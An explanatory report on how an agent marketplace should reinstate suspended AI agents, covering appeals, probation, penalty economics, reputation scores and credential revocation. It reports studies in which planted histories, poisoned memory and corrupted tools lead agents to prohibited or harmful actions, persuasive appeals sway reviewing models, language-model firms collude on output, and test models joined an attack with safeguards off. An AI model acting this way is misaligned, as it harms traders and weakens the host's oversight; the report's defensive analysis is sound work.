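An operator, or the agent itself, can write an appeal designed to persuade a language model with confident claims and invented authorities, even without hidden commands. The danger is greatest when the model can act on its conclusion. Constantin reports that in May 2026, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. Agoragentic allows a model only to advise on disputes, which would limit the damage if an appeal tricked it.

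The host can also test whether facts or rhetoric decided the appeal. It has another program reduce the appeal to a plain list of claims and checkable documents, then asks the reviewing model to decide again from the list. If the verdict changes, a person should hear the case. To measure how often persuasion works, the host can submit appeals for test agents it knows are at fault, writing half in plain language and half as persuasively as it can. If the model grants 10% of the plain appeals and 40% of the persuasive ones, it should not decide appeals alone.

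## Reinstating an agent

An agent can return to the marketplace because it won an appeal, because its operator repaired it, or because its penalty ended. The host knows something different about the agent in each case, which affects what the host should restore and how closely it should monitor the agent afterwards.

| Route back | What the host knows | What it should restore | Test before return | Probation |
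|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exoneration | the flag was wrong | everything the agent lost | none for the agent, but the monitor needs fixing | none |
| Repair | the agent was at fault and has changed | access in stages, with new credentials if the old ones leaked | recreate the original fault | until the agent has safely handled similar situations |
| Expiry | the penalty has run | access, while the finding stays on record | check whether the cause is still there | short, with a fixed end |

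### When the flag was wrong

The host should restore a cleared agent's access, credentials, standing and any frozen balance, and refund the deposit its operator paid to appeal. It should also correct its records. In the sequential test described earlier, one false flag multiplies an agent's score by 45, and the host excludes the agent at 198. If the host leaves the score at 45 after clearing the agent, a second false flag will push the score past 198.

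The monitor will probably flag a reinstated agent again the next day unless the host fixes the cause, such as a payment format that the monitor misreads. The fix should cover only that format. If the host exempted the agent from monitoring altogether, nobody would notice if an attacker took it over.

Probation would penalise an agent for something it did not do, but some appeals succeed only because the evidence is too weak. In the earlier example, the operator's invoices lowered the probability of fault to 50%, which is too low for exclusion but far above the 4.8% threshold for a one-day suspension. A supervised return is reasonable in such a case, as long as the host records it as a precaution, not a finding of fault.

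### After a repair

A repair has to remove the cause of the fault, which may lie in the agent's recent history instead of its model. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, built 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action. On normal tasks, agents took it 0–5% of the time. When the researchers inserted a record of unsafe work already in progress and told the agent to continue, the rate rose to 40–95% across the four model set-ups they tested, although the models had not changed. The inserted record also led agents to commit the harmful act more often than a direct request did, by 5 to 45 percentage points.

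These results suggest that clearing an agent's history can restore its normal behaviour but leaves it just as vulnerable to the same text. Wu and colleagues do not assume that recovery makes an agent immune, and they did not test agents after recovery. If a poisoned web page is still online, the operator should restart the agent with a clean memory and also show that it now resists the page.

Suppose the host thinks a repair has a 70% chance of having worked, and an unrepaired agent would obey the planted text in 40% of test runs. After one run in which the agent resists, the chance that it is faulty is 20%. After five such runs, the chance is 3%, which is below the threshold for suspension. This calculation holds only if the runs are independent, so the host should vary the wording and the setting. Otherwise, an operator could pass the test by blocking one sentence.

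Probation, the supervised return described earlier, can reveal problems that the tests missed. The host should measure it by the number of relevant situations the agent has handled rather than in days. For example, a week in which the agent read no outside web pages gives little evidence of whether a web page can still take it over.

The host also needs to expect false flags during probation. Fifty independent checks would flag 64% of honest agents at least once, so excluding agents for a single flag could remove most of those whose repairs had worked. If an agent has a 3% chance of being faulty, one flag raises that chance to about 60%, which is enough to justify suspending it again but below the 67% threshold for exclusion.

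### When the penalty ends

The host learns nothing new about an agent when its penalty ends. If the agent sold the same item twice because two copies shared a key, it will probably do so again unless someone has removed the second copy. The host should check that the original cause is gone and then restore access under a short probation. The probation needs an end date, or it becomes a second penalty that nobody decided to impose. The finding can stay on record, although how long it should lower the agent's ratings is a separate question.

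If a suspension lapses before anyone reviews the case, the host has not found the agent at fault. The host can keep some limits while it finishes investigating, but it should not record the agent as a past offender.

### Repair or removal

Agents that pass on an attacker's message may need less drastic treatment than the agent that first sent it. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attack agents from infected agents. An outsider has corrupted the instructions, memory or tools of an attack agent, while an infected agent answers correctly at first but changes its answers after talking to others. In the paper's experiments, stopping only the attack agents was not enough, because infected agents kept spreading the harmful content.

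The INFA-Guard defence estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. It also uses a map of which agents communicate with each other. An infection has to come from a neighbour, so INFA-Guard clears an apparently infected agent if no suspected agent is nearby and the agent's probability of infection is not rising. It then replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker. Infected agents stay in the system, but a language model rewrites their replies to remove harmful content.

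The table shows the share of agents that gave wrong or harmful output after three rounds of conversation, using GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Treatment of suspects | Misleading prompts (common-sense questions) | Corrupted tools | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59% | 68% | 38% |
| G-Safeguard | cuts their connections | 32% | 13% | 18% |
| AgentXposed | removes them | 49% | 50% | 25% |
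| AgentXposed | redirects them to their task | 55% | 49% | 27% |
| INFA-Guard | replaces attackers, corrects infected agents | 23% | 2% | 6% |

INFA-Guard did best, but it detects attackers differently from the other systems, so the table does not show how much of its advantage comes from repair. When Zhou and colleagues took out the replacement and correction step, the share of bad output rose to 12.9%, the worst result from removing any single component. The two versions of AgentXposed allow a more direct comparison because they detect suspects in the same way. Across five kinds of test and two models, redirecting suspects worked better than removing them in six cases and worse in four.

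Tests of PropGuard, the defence described earlier that corrects the source of harmful content and reruns later work, support repair more clearly. With repair, teams withstood 97% of attacks through tools and 93% through memory. When PropGuard used the same detection but cut off the sources, the figures were 87% and 85%. Judging by the percentages, each test probably had about 60 tasks, so each gap amounts to only five or six tasks. Yan and colleagues, who developed PropGuard, also retested INFA-Guard and got weaker results than its designers did. After attacks through tools, 18% of agents gave bad output, compared with 2% in the original tests.

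A marketplace host cannot apply INFA-Guard directly because it has no right to replace one operator's agent with a copy of another's. The closest equivalent is for the operator to rebuild the agent from a clean version. In a marketplace, Zhou and colleagues' attack agents would count as compromised, so replacing their corrupted parts would be a repair, even though they treat it as removing an attacker in their experiment. Correcting a reply does not show that the agent is safe to trade again, since the text that misled it may still be in its memory.

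### Whether a new model version inherits the finding

Operators regularly move their agents to new model versions. If a new version always started with a clean record, an operator could escape any finding by making a trivial update. If it always inherited the old record, the operator would gain nothing by fixing the problem.

A better rule is to attach each finding to whatever caused the fault. If the cause was planted text in an agent's memory, the finding should still apply to a new model that keeps the same memory. A finding about the operator's instructions should last until the instructions change, and a finding that the operator committed fraud should apply to all its agents, whatever model they use. If the model caused the fault, the operator can ask the host to test the new version as it would any other repair. The finding should stand until the agent passes, because the operator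 is the one claiming that something has changed.

The conditions in which the model ran also matter. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack, along with an internal research model that was responsible for much of the activity. The company was testing both models with some safeguards switched off, so the attack is weaker evidence against an agent that runs GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards on.

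According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company also paused some training and evaluation, extended its monitoring to all internal uses involving tools, and restricted internet access. Replacing the models alone might not have prevented a repeat of the attack, and the new controls might prevent one even with the old models.

An operator who wants credit for the previous version's two years of honest trading should also accept the findings against that version. Sometimes the model's provider changes the version without consulting the operator, and then neither the good record nor the findings are fully reliable. The host can rerun its tests on a sample of the affected agents.

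### A public map of penalties and returns

Operators can plan a return only if they know the conditions in advance. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose publishing them as a governance graph. It works as follows:

1. Each state in the graph is a standing an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. The state determines which actions the agent may take.
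2. Monitoring software collects evidence from observable conduct, such as prices, messages and records of actions.
3. If the evidence meets a condition in the graph, the agent moves to another state. Each such transition has its own trigger and can carry a penalty, a duration and a waiting period before it can happen again.
4. Some transitions lead to harsher states, while restorative ones lead back towards full access.

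A public file called the manifest lists the states, transitions and rules. The enforcing software can make only the listed transitions, so a host could not quietly turn a suspension into an exclusion.

The simplest graph has two states, active and suspended, and about three settings to choose. With only two states, a small pricing oddity gets the same response as systematic market manipulation. Adding a warning raises the number of settings to about nine, and adding fines raises it to at least 18. Pierucci and colleagues caution that extra states help only if they capture differences in behaviour that matter, since a complicated graph is harder to understand and set correctly.

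### The market experiment

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, tested a governance graph on collusion. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make. They could not communicate, but they could still collude if each specialised in one product and left the other to its rival.

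The firms played with no rules, with a written ban on collusion in their prompts, and under a governance graph. Under the graph, penalties rose from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, then to a suspension of a few rounds. Warnings and suspensions expired with time. A fined firm could earn a credit after two rounds of improved market behaviour and use it to reduce its fine by one level. Each round, the firm received a notice of its status and how many more clean rounds it needed.

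Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each set of rules 90 times, across six combinations of models. They graded collusion in tiers from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market was.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |

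The graph reduced collusion in all six combinations, while the written ban made little difference. The software issued mostly mild penalties, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions. It refused 244 requests for suspension because the evidence had not lasted long enough.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of restoration. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried different timings and numbers of credits while choosing the rules, but their main comparison does not include a version with the same fines and without restoration. The firms earned only 30 credits in 90 runs, so the fines may have produced most of the result.

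It is also unclear how many penalties were deserved. Under the graph, 43 runs ended with only mild collusion. Only nine of the 90 runs had no warning or penalty, so at least 34 of those 43 had one. The penalties may have stopped collusion early, or some may have been false alarms. The experiment's graph has no transition for exoneration, so a wrongly fined firm could recover only the same way as a guilty one. A host that used such a graph should add a transition that cancels the finding, refunds the fine and returns the agent to its earlier state.

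Another weakness is that a firm's return could depend on its rival. Relief required each product's market to be competitive enough, as measured by its concentration. If one firm splits its output evenly between the products but the other still makes only the first, the second product has a single seller, so the reformed firm may have to wait for its rival to change. In a marketplace, the conditions for return should depend on things the operator controls.

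### How long a suspension should last

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a penalty deters collusion if the expected loss from it is at least as large as the profit from colluding. When monitors make mistakes, honest agents are penalized too, which is a reason to let penalties end.

Economists studied this problem in cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to limit output but can each see only the market price, which may fall because a firm cheated or because demand was weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed level, all the firms compete normally for a fixed time and then return to the agreement. No firm actually cheats, so every one of these punishments is a response to weak demand. The firms still punish low prices because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

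In an earlier model by James Friedman, the punishment was permanent. This does the firms no harm if they have perfect information, because none of them ever triggers it. But in one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5% chance of setting off a punishment in any normal week. At that rate, ten-week punishments happen about once a year, while a permanent one would end the cartel after 40 weeks on average.

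A host can make a similar calculation for a single agent. Suppose an honest agent earns 1 unit in each round it is active and nothing while suspended. Let

- d be the value now of one unit earned in the next round,
- a be the chance per round that the host suspends an honest agent by mistake,
- b be the chance that the host suspends an agent that cheats in that round,
- T be the length of the suspension in rounds, and
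- V be the expected value of an honest agent's present and future earnings at the start of an active round.

The agent earns 1 now. In the next round, it is either still active, with value V, or starting a suspension. A suspended agent has to wait T rounds before its value is V again, so that prospect is worth only dᵀV. Therefore

V = 1 + d[(1 − a)V + a·dᵀV]

and solving for V gives

V = 1 / (1 − d(1 − a + a·dᵀ))

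This is a special case of Green and Porter's formula, in which firms can still earn something during a punishment.

A suspension costs the agent (1 − dᵀ)V. Cheating once raises the chance of suspension from a to b, and the loss starts one round later. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the one-time gain is less than

d(b − a)(1 − dᵀ)V

If cheating once does not pay, cheating repeatedly does not pay either, because the agent faces the same choice each time it returns.

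The table uses d = 0.99, a = 0.02 and b = 0.9. For permanent exclusion, dᵀ is zero.

| Length of suspension | Value to an honest agent (V) | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 98 | 0.9 |
| 10 rounds | 84 | 7 |
| 30 rounds | 66 | 15 |
| 100 rounds | 44 | 24 |
| Permanent | 34 | 29 |

With no false alarms, V would be 100 for any length of suspension. Permanent exclusion deters gains about four times as large as a ten-round suspension does, but it leaves an honest agent with 60% less value. If a round is a day and a unit is the $240 that an agent in the marketplace earns, the difference is about $12,000 per honest agent. The host should choose the shortest suspension that deters the cheating it expects. Seven rounds are enough to deter cheating that gains 5 units.

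Reducing false alarms helps more than lengthening the penalty. If the false alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, the value of honest trading to an agent under permanent exclusion would rise from 34 to 83. Agents would then have more to lose by cheating, so the rule would deter cheating for gains of up to 74.

A host also has two advantages over the firms in Green and Porter's model. It can suspend a single agent, whereas those firms cannot single out a suspect and so must punish everyone. It can also investigate after the alarm. Reinstating agents found to be honest reduces the harm from false alarms without weakening deterrence, provided the host rarely clears a cheating agent by mistake.

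The calculation assumes that whoever controls the agent cares about its future earnings. It does not show whether agents built on language models respond to penalties this way. It also assumes that the operator cannot register a replacement. If a new account costs 2 units and starts trading the next day, a suspension cannot cost a cheat much more than 2 units.

### When permanent exclusion is still right

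Short suspensions are hardest to justify when the penalty cannot change the agent's behaviour. A misaligned agent should stay out until its operator can show that the agent is fixed. If no repair is possible, the exclusion is permanent in practice.

Permanent exclusion can also be the only penalty large enough to deter cheating. In the table, a 100-round suspension deters gains of up to 24 units, so deterring a gain of 28 requires a much longer suspension or a permanent ban. Above 29 units, even a permanent ban is not enough, and the host has to limit what an agent can gain by cheating, for example with a spending cap or a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats.

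Some harms are so great that the host should not risk a repeat. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent would cause serious harm if it returned, and exclusion would cost an honest operator $175,000. Exclusion is justified by the threshold formula if the harm would exceed about $1.6 million. A leak of every customer's payment details might reach that figure, unlike a run of late deliveries.

If signed records prove a breach and further evidence shows that the operator planned it as a fraud, there is little risk of excluding an honest operator. Even so, the operator should be able to reopen the case with new evidence, such as proof that someone had stolen its key. Neither side can test that evidence without the case file and a copy of the agent, so the host should keep the file and ask the operator to preserve a copy.

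## Correcting an agent's reputation record

An agent that wins its appeal can trade again, but buyers may still avoid it because of bad ratings it received in the meantime. Marketplaces often combine ratings into one score, and a forged or mistaken rating keeps lowering that score until someone removes it. The host must decide how long a true finding should count against an agent that has served its penalty.

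### How the beta score works

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple score for online traders:

score = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

where g is the number of good reports and b the number of bad ones. The score estimates the chance that the agent's next trade will go well. It is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is given the reports so far. An agent with no reports starts at 0.5, and one with seven good reports and one bad report has a score of 0.8.

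Suppose an agent in the marketplace has 20 good reports and one bad one, which gives it a score of 21/23, or 0.91. A rival then files a forged bad report from each of 15 new accounts, and the score falls to 21/38, or 0.55. Deleting the forged reports would immediately restore it to 0.91. If they stay, the agent needs 158 more good reports to get back to 0.91, while a brand-new account needs only ten to reach that score. An honest operator would therefore do better to abandon the agent's name and start again, as a cheat would.

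People can forge good reports too. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising one another and making some honest sales first.

### Weighting reporters and fading old reports

One defence is to give more weight to reporters with good records of their own. Under Jøsang and Ismail's rule, a single report from an agent with G good and B bad reports counts as

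2G / (3(B + 2) + 2G)

A report from a new account counts as 0, one from an account with five good reports counts as 0.63, and one from an agent with 20 good reports and one bad report counts as 0.82.

Another defence is to give older reports less weight. The basic formula assumes that an agent's chance of behaving well never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out, but a model update or an attack can change it suddenly. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply all earlier reports by a "forgetting factor" whenever a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, each new report reduces the weight of every older one by 10%.

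The table shows each rule applied separately to the example, assuming that the genuine reporters each have 20 good reports and one bad, and that the agent's one genuine bad report was its first.

| | Plain score | Weighted by reporter | Fading, factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| After 15 forged reports from new accounts | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| After 15 forged reports from accounts with five good reports each | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

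Weighting complaints by the complainant's sales record blocks false complaints from new accounts, but an attacker can get around it by first making five small, honest sales from each account. It also gives no weight to honest newcomers' true complaints about a fraud. And a good record as a seller does not show that an agent tells the truth about its competitors.

Forged bad reports against an agent also reduce the weight of its own reports about others. With 16 bad reports on its record, that weight is 0.43 instead of 0.82. When the host clears an agent, it should therefore also recalculate the scores of the agents that agent has rated.

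Fading makes a fresh attack worse because the forged reports are the newest. It also speeds recovery, so 34 good reports bring the score back to 0.90. A cheat can exploit this by offsetting 15 true complaints with 34 tiny sales. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to reports on larger transactions, which would make this trick more expensive.

If reports lose weight over time, a cheating agent only has to wait for its bad ones to fade. An honest agent under suspension would lose the benefit of its past good trades, since it cannot earn new ones. The host should pause the fading during a suspension and restore the reports' earlier weights if the suspension turns out to be a mistake.

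### The cost of free identities

The problem of abandoned names is older than AI agents. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when anyone can get a new identity for free. In its model, strangers meet at random and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Some players leave after every round, and newcomers replace them.

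When players cannot change their names, they can cooperate with everyone except those who have just cheated, and nearly all of them behave well. When they can change names freely, a player who cheats can return as a newcomer and everyone will cooperate with it again. Players can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues". In the model, veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it until they have a record. On eBay, dues might mean waiting longer for a delivery or accepting a lower price. A player who cheats and returns under a new name then loses at least as much as it gained by cheating.

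If a share α of the players leaves each round, the average gain per player falls from 1 to about

1 − α/(2 − α)

If a tenth of the players leave each round, that is 0.95, so free names reduce the group's possible gains by about 5%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does substantially better in a large group whose members sometimes make mistakes. If everyone instead stops cooperating after any single act of cheating, the arrangement works perfectly until someone cheats by mistake, which ends cooperation permanently.

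An established participant who cheats by accident has to accept the worse treatment given to newcomers again, because otherwise anyone who cheated on purpose could claim it was an accident. If an agent excluded by mistake comes back under a new name, its operator is in the same position, because buyers cannot tell the agent from a returning fraudster.

### Remedies and their effect on the wrongly excluded

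The host can make new identities more expensive, or limit how many an operator can have. Suppose a cheat can make $500 before the host catches it:

| Remedy | Cost to an honest newcomer | Further loss after a mistaken exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of newcomers | poor terms at first | the same poor terms again |
| $500 entry fee | $500 | another $500 to return |
| $500 deposit | the use of the money while the host holds it | up to $500 if the host keeps it |
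| One identity per operator | proof of who it is | no way back unless the host reverses its decision |

An entry fee lets buyers trust newcomers immediately, but it burdens small operators most. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, some players care 100 times as much about money as others. A fee large enough to stop the rich players from cheating keeps the poor ones out.

A deposit is cheaper for honest operators because they get it back when they leave. If the host wrongly kept the $500 deposits of 2% of honest operators, the average loss would be $10, although each operator affected would lose the full $500. Friedman and Resnick note that deposits require a central authority to decide who has misbehaved. In a marketplace, the host is already that authority, and it should give operators a chance to appeal before it keeps their deposits.

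Tying identities to operators need not reveal who they are. Friedman and Resnick describe a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, which works as follows:

1. The operator creates a new pair of cryptographic keys and disguises the public one by multiplying it by a random number.
2. It signs the disguised key with its real identity and sends it to an intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks that the operator has never had an identifier for this marketplace, and signs the disguised key without being able to read it.
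4. The operator removes the disguise and is left with a signed key that proves it has only one identity there.

The intermediary knows that the operator has an identifier but not which one, as long as the operator waits a while before using it. For AI agents, the limit has to apply to operators because one operator can start thousands of agents. A dishonest operator can still get around the limit by registering another company.

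A related proposal for agents on several blockchains, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, attaches penalties to an agent's central identity. If the agent cuts its link to the blockchain where it misbehaved, it keeps the penalty but loses the good reputation it earned there. This stops cheats from shedding their penalties, but it also stops honest agents from shedding mistaken ones.

Free identities do help honest operators in one way, by letting them get around a bad decision. A mistaken exclusion harms an operator far less if it can register a replacement the next day, so a host that prevents this needs a much better appeal process.

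### Public records that nobody can delete

Agents from different companies can already share a public record under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for registering agents on blockchains. One of its registries stores identities and another stores feedback. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 registered identities and 527,270 pieces of feedback across 26 networks.

The standard offers two ways to deal with a disputed report. The reviewer who gave it can revoke it, which removes it from the average score but leaves it visible, marked as revoked. Anyone can also attach a response. For example, the agent might show that it paid a refund, or a monitoring service might label the report as spam. But a response does not change the score, and the registry has no judge who can remove a false report, so only the reviewer who gave it can withdraw it.

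An early draft of the standard required an agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. This would have blocked forged complaints from strangers, but it would also have let an agent refuse reviewers it expected to complain. The version now in use lets any account rate an agent, except accounts belonging to the agent's owner or authorised operators (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*).

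Xiong and colleagues examined all the feedback records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, more than 150,000 in total. Depending on the chain, 98.7% to 100% of the records contained neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. To look for fake reviewers, they traced the account that first sent money to each reviewer and treated reviewers with a common source as coordinated.

| Blockchain | Reviewers suspected of coordination | Share of feedback from them | Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | Median cost of one report |
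|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% | 5.5 cents |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% | 0.42 cents |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% | 0.27 cents |

These shares may be too high, because unrelated people can have the same first funder if they all withdrew money from one exchange. But the largest groups of reviewers also behaved suspiciously, moving through long lists of agents and giving them similar scores with the same labels.

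A single report can ruin an agent's average because the registry averages numbers without a fixed scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 reports averaging 99.9, and one report of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. Limiting reports to a scale of 0 to 100 would stop this attack, but one perfect rating could still lift the median agent's average above 90.

Reviewers seem to rarely use their power to revoke reports. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found no revocations among the 980 reports on the first 10,000 agents. One account had written 645 of those reports. The absence of revocations does not show that the reports were accurate, since someone who files reports in bulk has little reason to correct them.

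Removing suspicious feedback in bulk also harms some agents. An agent that loses all its reports is treated as a newcomer again and has to rebuild its reputation, even if some of the reports were genuine. Where other feedback remained, removing the suspicious reports typically lowered an agent's average score by 11 points on Ethereum and raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A host that removes reports should tell the affected operators and let them show which ones came from real trades.

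Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a real transaction, capping each reviewer's influence and using a median instead of a mean. A median would have protected the agent with 15 forged reports, since 20 of its 36 reports were still good, but five more forgeries would have made the median bad. They also suggest that reviewers put down a stake and lose it if someone successfully disputes their report. As with fines for false accusations, the host would have to be careful not to take the stakes of honest reviewers.

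*AgentValve* (2026) uses a network of trust to limit the influence of fake accounts. An attacker's identities together cannot get more credit than honest agents have chosen to extend to the group, no matter how many the attacker creates. The drawback of any such network is that an honest newcomer also needs someone to vouch for it.

### Removing an agent but keeping its history

A registry with a central operator can do more about a disputed record. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) describes a registry in development that keeps proofs of identity on a blockchain and reputation data on ordinary servers. The registry can remove an agent if its verifiers find malicious behaviour or if it validates a report about the agent. Other agents can then no longer find the removed agent through the registry's search, but the registry may keep the agent's history for audits and disputes.

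Requiring validation before removal is clearly better than counting every report automatically. Keeping the history is also sensible, because an operator cannot contest a record that no longer exists, and the host may need old reports to recognise a repeat forger. But a later reader may find the accusation without the outcome. When a host overturns a finding, it should attach the reversal to the original entry and calculate the public score only from reports that still stand.

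Goenka and colleagues also keep scores from other registries separate from their own and label each with its source. This makes a mistake easier to trace. If the registry blended all the scores into one number, an operator would have trouble finding which report had lowered it.

### What credit reporting can teach

US credit reporting has had a formal correction process for more than 50 years. Lenders tell credit bureaus whether people repay their debts, and other lenders use the resulting reports and scores. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, as later amended, a person can see their file and dispute an entry free of charge. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if the person sends more information during that time. It must pass the dispute to whoever supplied the entry, and correct or delete anything inaccurate or anything it cannot verify.

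The rule on unverified entries puts the burden of proof on the accuser. In the marketplace, the host would ask the 15 accounts to support their reports, and delete the reports if the accounts did not reply. Under the blockchain standard, the reports stay even if the accounts do not reply.

A bad operator could abuse this rule by disputing every true complaint and hoping some witnesses fail to answer. If 30% ignored the host's request, an agent with ten true complaints would have three removed. The host can prevent this by asking for evidence, such as a signed message or proof of payment, when the reporter files the complaint. US law also lets credit bureaus reject frivolous disputes.

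Even with these rights, many credit files contain mistakes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had 1,001 people check their reports from the three main bureaus, and published the results in 2013. It found that:

- 26% identified at least one error that could affect their credit;
- 21% had a report changed after they disputed it;
- 13% saw a change in their credit score;
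- 5% saw their score rise enough to put them in a lower risk category, which could get them cheaper loans.

The participants had help looking for errors, so people checking alone would probably find fewer. In a follow-up published in 2015, the FTC contacted 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favour. Almost 70% still thought at least one disputed entry was wrong. They may have been mistaken, but a right to dispute does not end every disagreement. In such cases, the law lets people add a short statement to their file, much like a response in an agent registry.

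Most negative entries on US credit reports expire after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten. These limits do not apply to reports used for some large transactions, such as loans of $150,000 or more. An agent marketplace could likewise let minor findings expire sooner for small trades than for large ones.

The host can set the expiry date by checking how long a finding continues to predict trouble. Suppose 10% of agents with a month-old finding are at fault again, but only 1% of those with a six-month-old finding. If 1% is also the base rate for all agents, the older finding no longer helps predict faults and should stop lowering an agent's score. The comparison should include agents whose operators have abandoned them, or it will leave out the worst offenders.

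Credit reporting differs from agent reputation systems in several ways. People cannot easily replace their credit history, so the law does not need entry fees or deposits to make a bad record matter, as it may for agents. Credit bureaus know which lender supplied each entry, and lenders have a legal duty to investigate disputes, but reports about agents may come from untraceable accounts. A lender can check a missed payment against its own books, while an accusation of fraud may depend on what an agent was trying to do.

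The time limits are also far too long for AI agents. An operator whose honest agent lost all its customers over a forged report would lose $7,200 in 30 days, and a seven-year-old entry would probably describe a model that nobody still runs. The act doesn't directly help most operators either, because it protects consumers, not companies. A marketplace would have to put the right to dispute reports in its contracts, with a deadline of perhaps three days, and leave disputed reports without evidence out of the score until it had decided the dispute.

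## Revoking and restoring credentials across networks

A host that clears an agent can correct its own records within minutes. The agent's credential is harder to restore, because other marketplaces may have stopped accepting it and may never learn that the host was wrong. Websites have long had a similar problem with security certificates.

### How certificates work

A certificate contains a public key, information about its holder, such as a website's name, and the signature of a certificate authority. The holder keeps the matching private key secret. When a browser connects to a site, it checks the authority's signature, the name and the expiry date, and makes the site prove it has the private key. An agent's credential can work the same way, with the operator's name in place of the website's.

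The authority takes no part in the connection, so its signature still looks valid after it has changed its mind about the holder. It has three main ways to stop browsers from accepting the certificate:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | the authority regularly publishes a signed list of cancelled certificates | copies go out of date between updates |
| Status query | the browser asks the authority about one certificate | the authority learns who visits which site, and many browsers go ahead if no answer comes |
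| Short lifetime | the authority refuses to renew the certificate | the certificate works until it expires |

The web is moving towards shorter-lived certificates. Let's Encrypt, a large free certificate authority, shut down its status-query service in 2025. Since March 2026, new web certificates can last at most 200 days, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029.

Short-lived credentials also make removals easier to reverse. A restored agent can collect a new credential and show it to whoever it trades with next, whereas marketplaces that rely on a revocation list keep blocking the agent until each of them fetches a new copy.

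The ban is the slower of the two. With one-hour credentials, a bad agent can keep trading for up to an hour after the host decides to cut it off, which means up to $200 of harm at the earlier rate of 20 units a day. The host also has to issue 240,000 credentials a day for its 10,000 agents, and if its issuing service fails for an hour, no agent can trade.

### The one reversible state

RFC 5280, the internet standard for certificates and revocation lists, defines reason codes for revocation, almost all of which are final. The exception is "certificateHold", which marks a certificate as temporarily suspended. Wikipedia's *Certificate revocation list* gives the example of someone who may have lost a private key. If the key turns up and nobody else had access to it, the authority can drop the certificate from future lists, making it valid again. Otherwise, the authority can make the revocation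 permanent.

The Baseline Requirements, a set of rules that browser makers and certificate authorities have agreed on, forbid this state in revocation lists for website certificates, as Mozilla's guidance explains. Another rule requires an authority to keep every revocation entry until the certificate has expired, so an authority that put a web certificate on hold would have no permitted way to release it.

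There are good practical reasons for the ban on putting certificates on hold. Browsers update their revocation data at different times, so a site whose certificate came off hold would work for some visitors and fail for others. If revocation entries could disappear, investigators would find it harder to establish whether a certificate was valid on a given day. And a site owner can often get a replacement within minutes, so restoring the old certificate would bring little benefit.

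A marketplace should therefore avoid revoking credentials to suspend agents. The host can leave the credential intact, record the suspension in its own database, and lift it with a single change. It should revoke a credential only after a final exclusion or when someone may have stolen the key. A stolen key does not prove that the operator did anything wrong, so the operator should get a new credential immediately and keep its trading record.

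The drawback is that a compromised agent could keep trading elsewhere while the host investigates. The host can warn other marketplaces with a separate notice that expires after a day or so.

### DigiCert's mass revocation

A replacement credential helps only if the holder can install it in time. In July 2024, DigiCert, a large certificate authority, discovered a mistake in how it had checked that customers controlled their websites. Customers could prove control by adding a random value to their domain's records. In some cases the value needed an underscore in front so that it could not match the name of a real subdomain, and DigiCert had left the underscore out (DigiCert, 2024). The mistake affected about 0.4% of its domain validations, or 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers, according to an alert from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre.

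The Baseline Requirements gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke all of these certificates, although the customers had done nothing wrong. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company's public incident report, gives this timeline in UTC:

- **29 July, 22:36:** DigiCert tells customers that it will revoke the certificates within 24 hours.
- **30 July, 11:33:** It learns that a customer has asked a court to stop it.
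- **30 July, 19:01:** The court grants a temporary restraining order.
- **30 July, 19:52:** DigiCert decides to allow up to 120 hours for all the revocations.
- **3 August:** It revokes the last of the 83,267 certificates.

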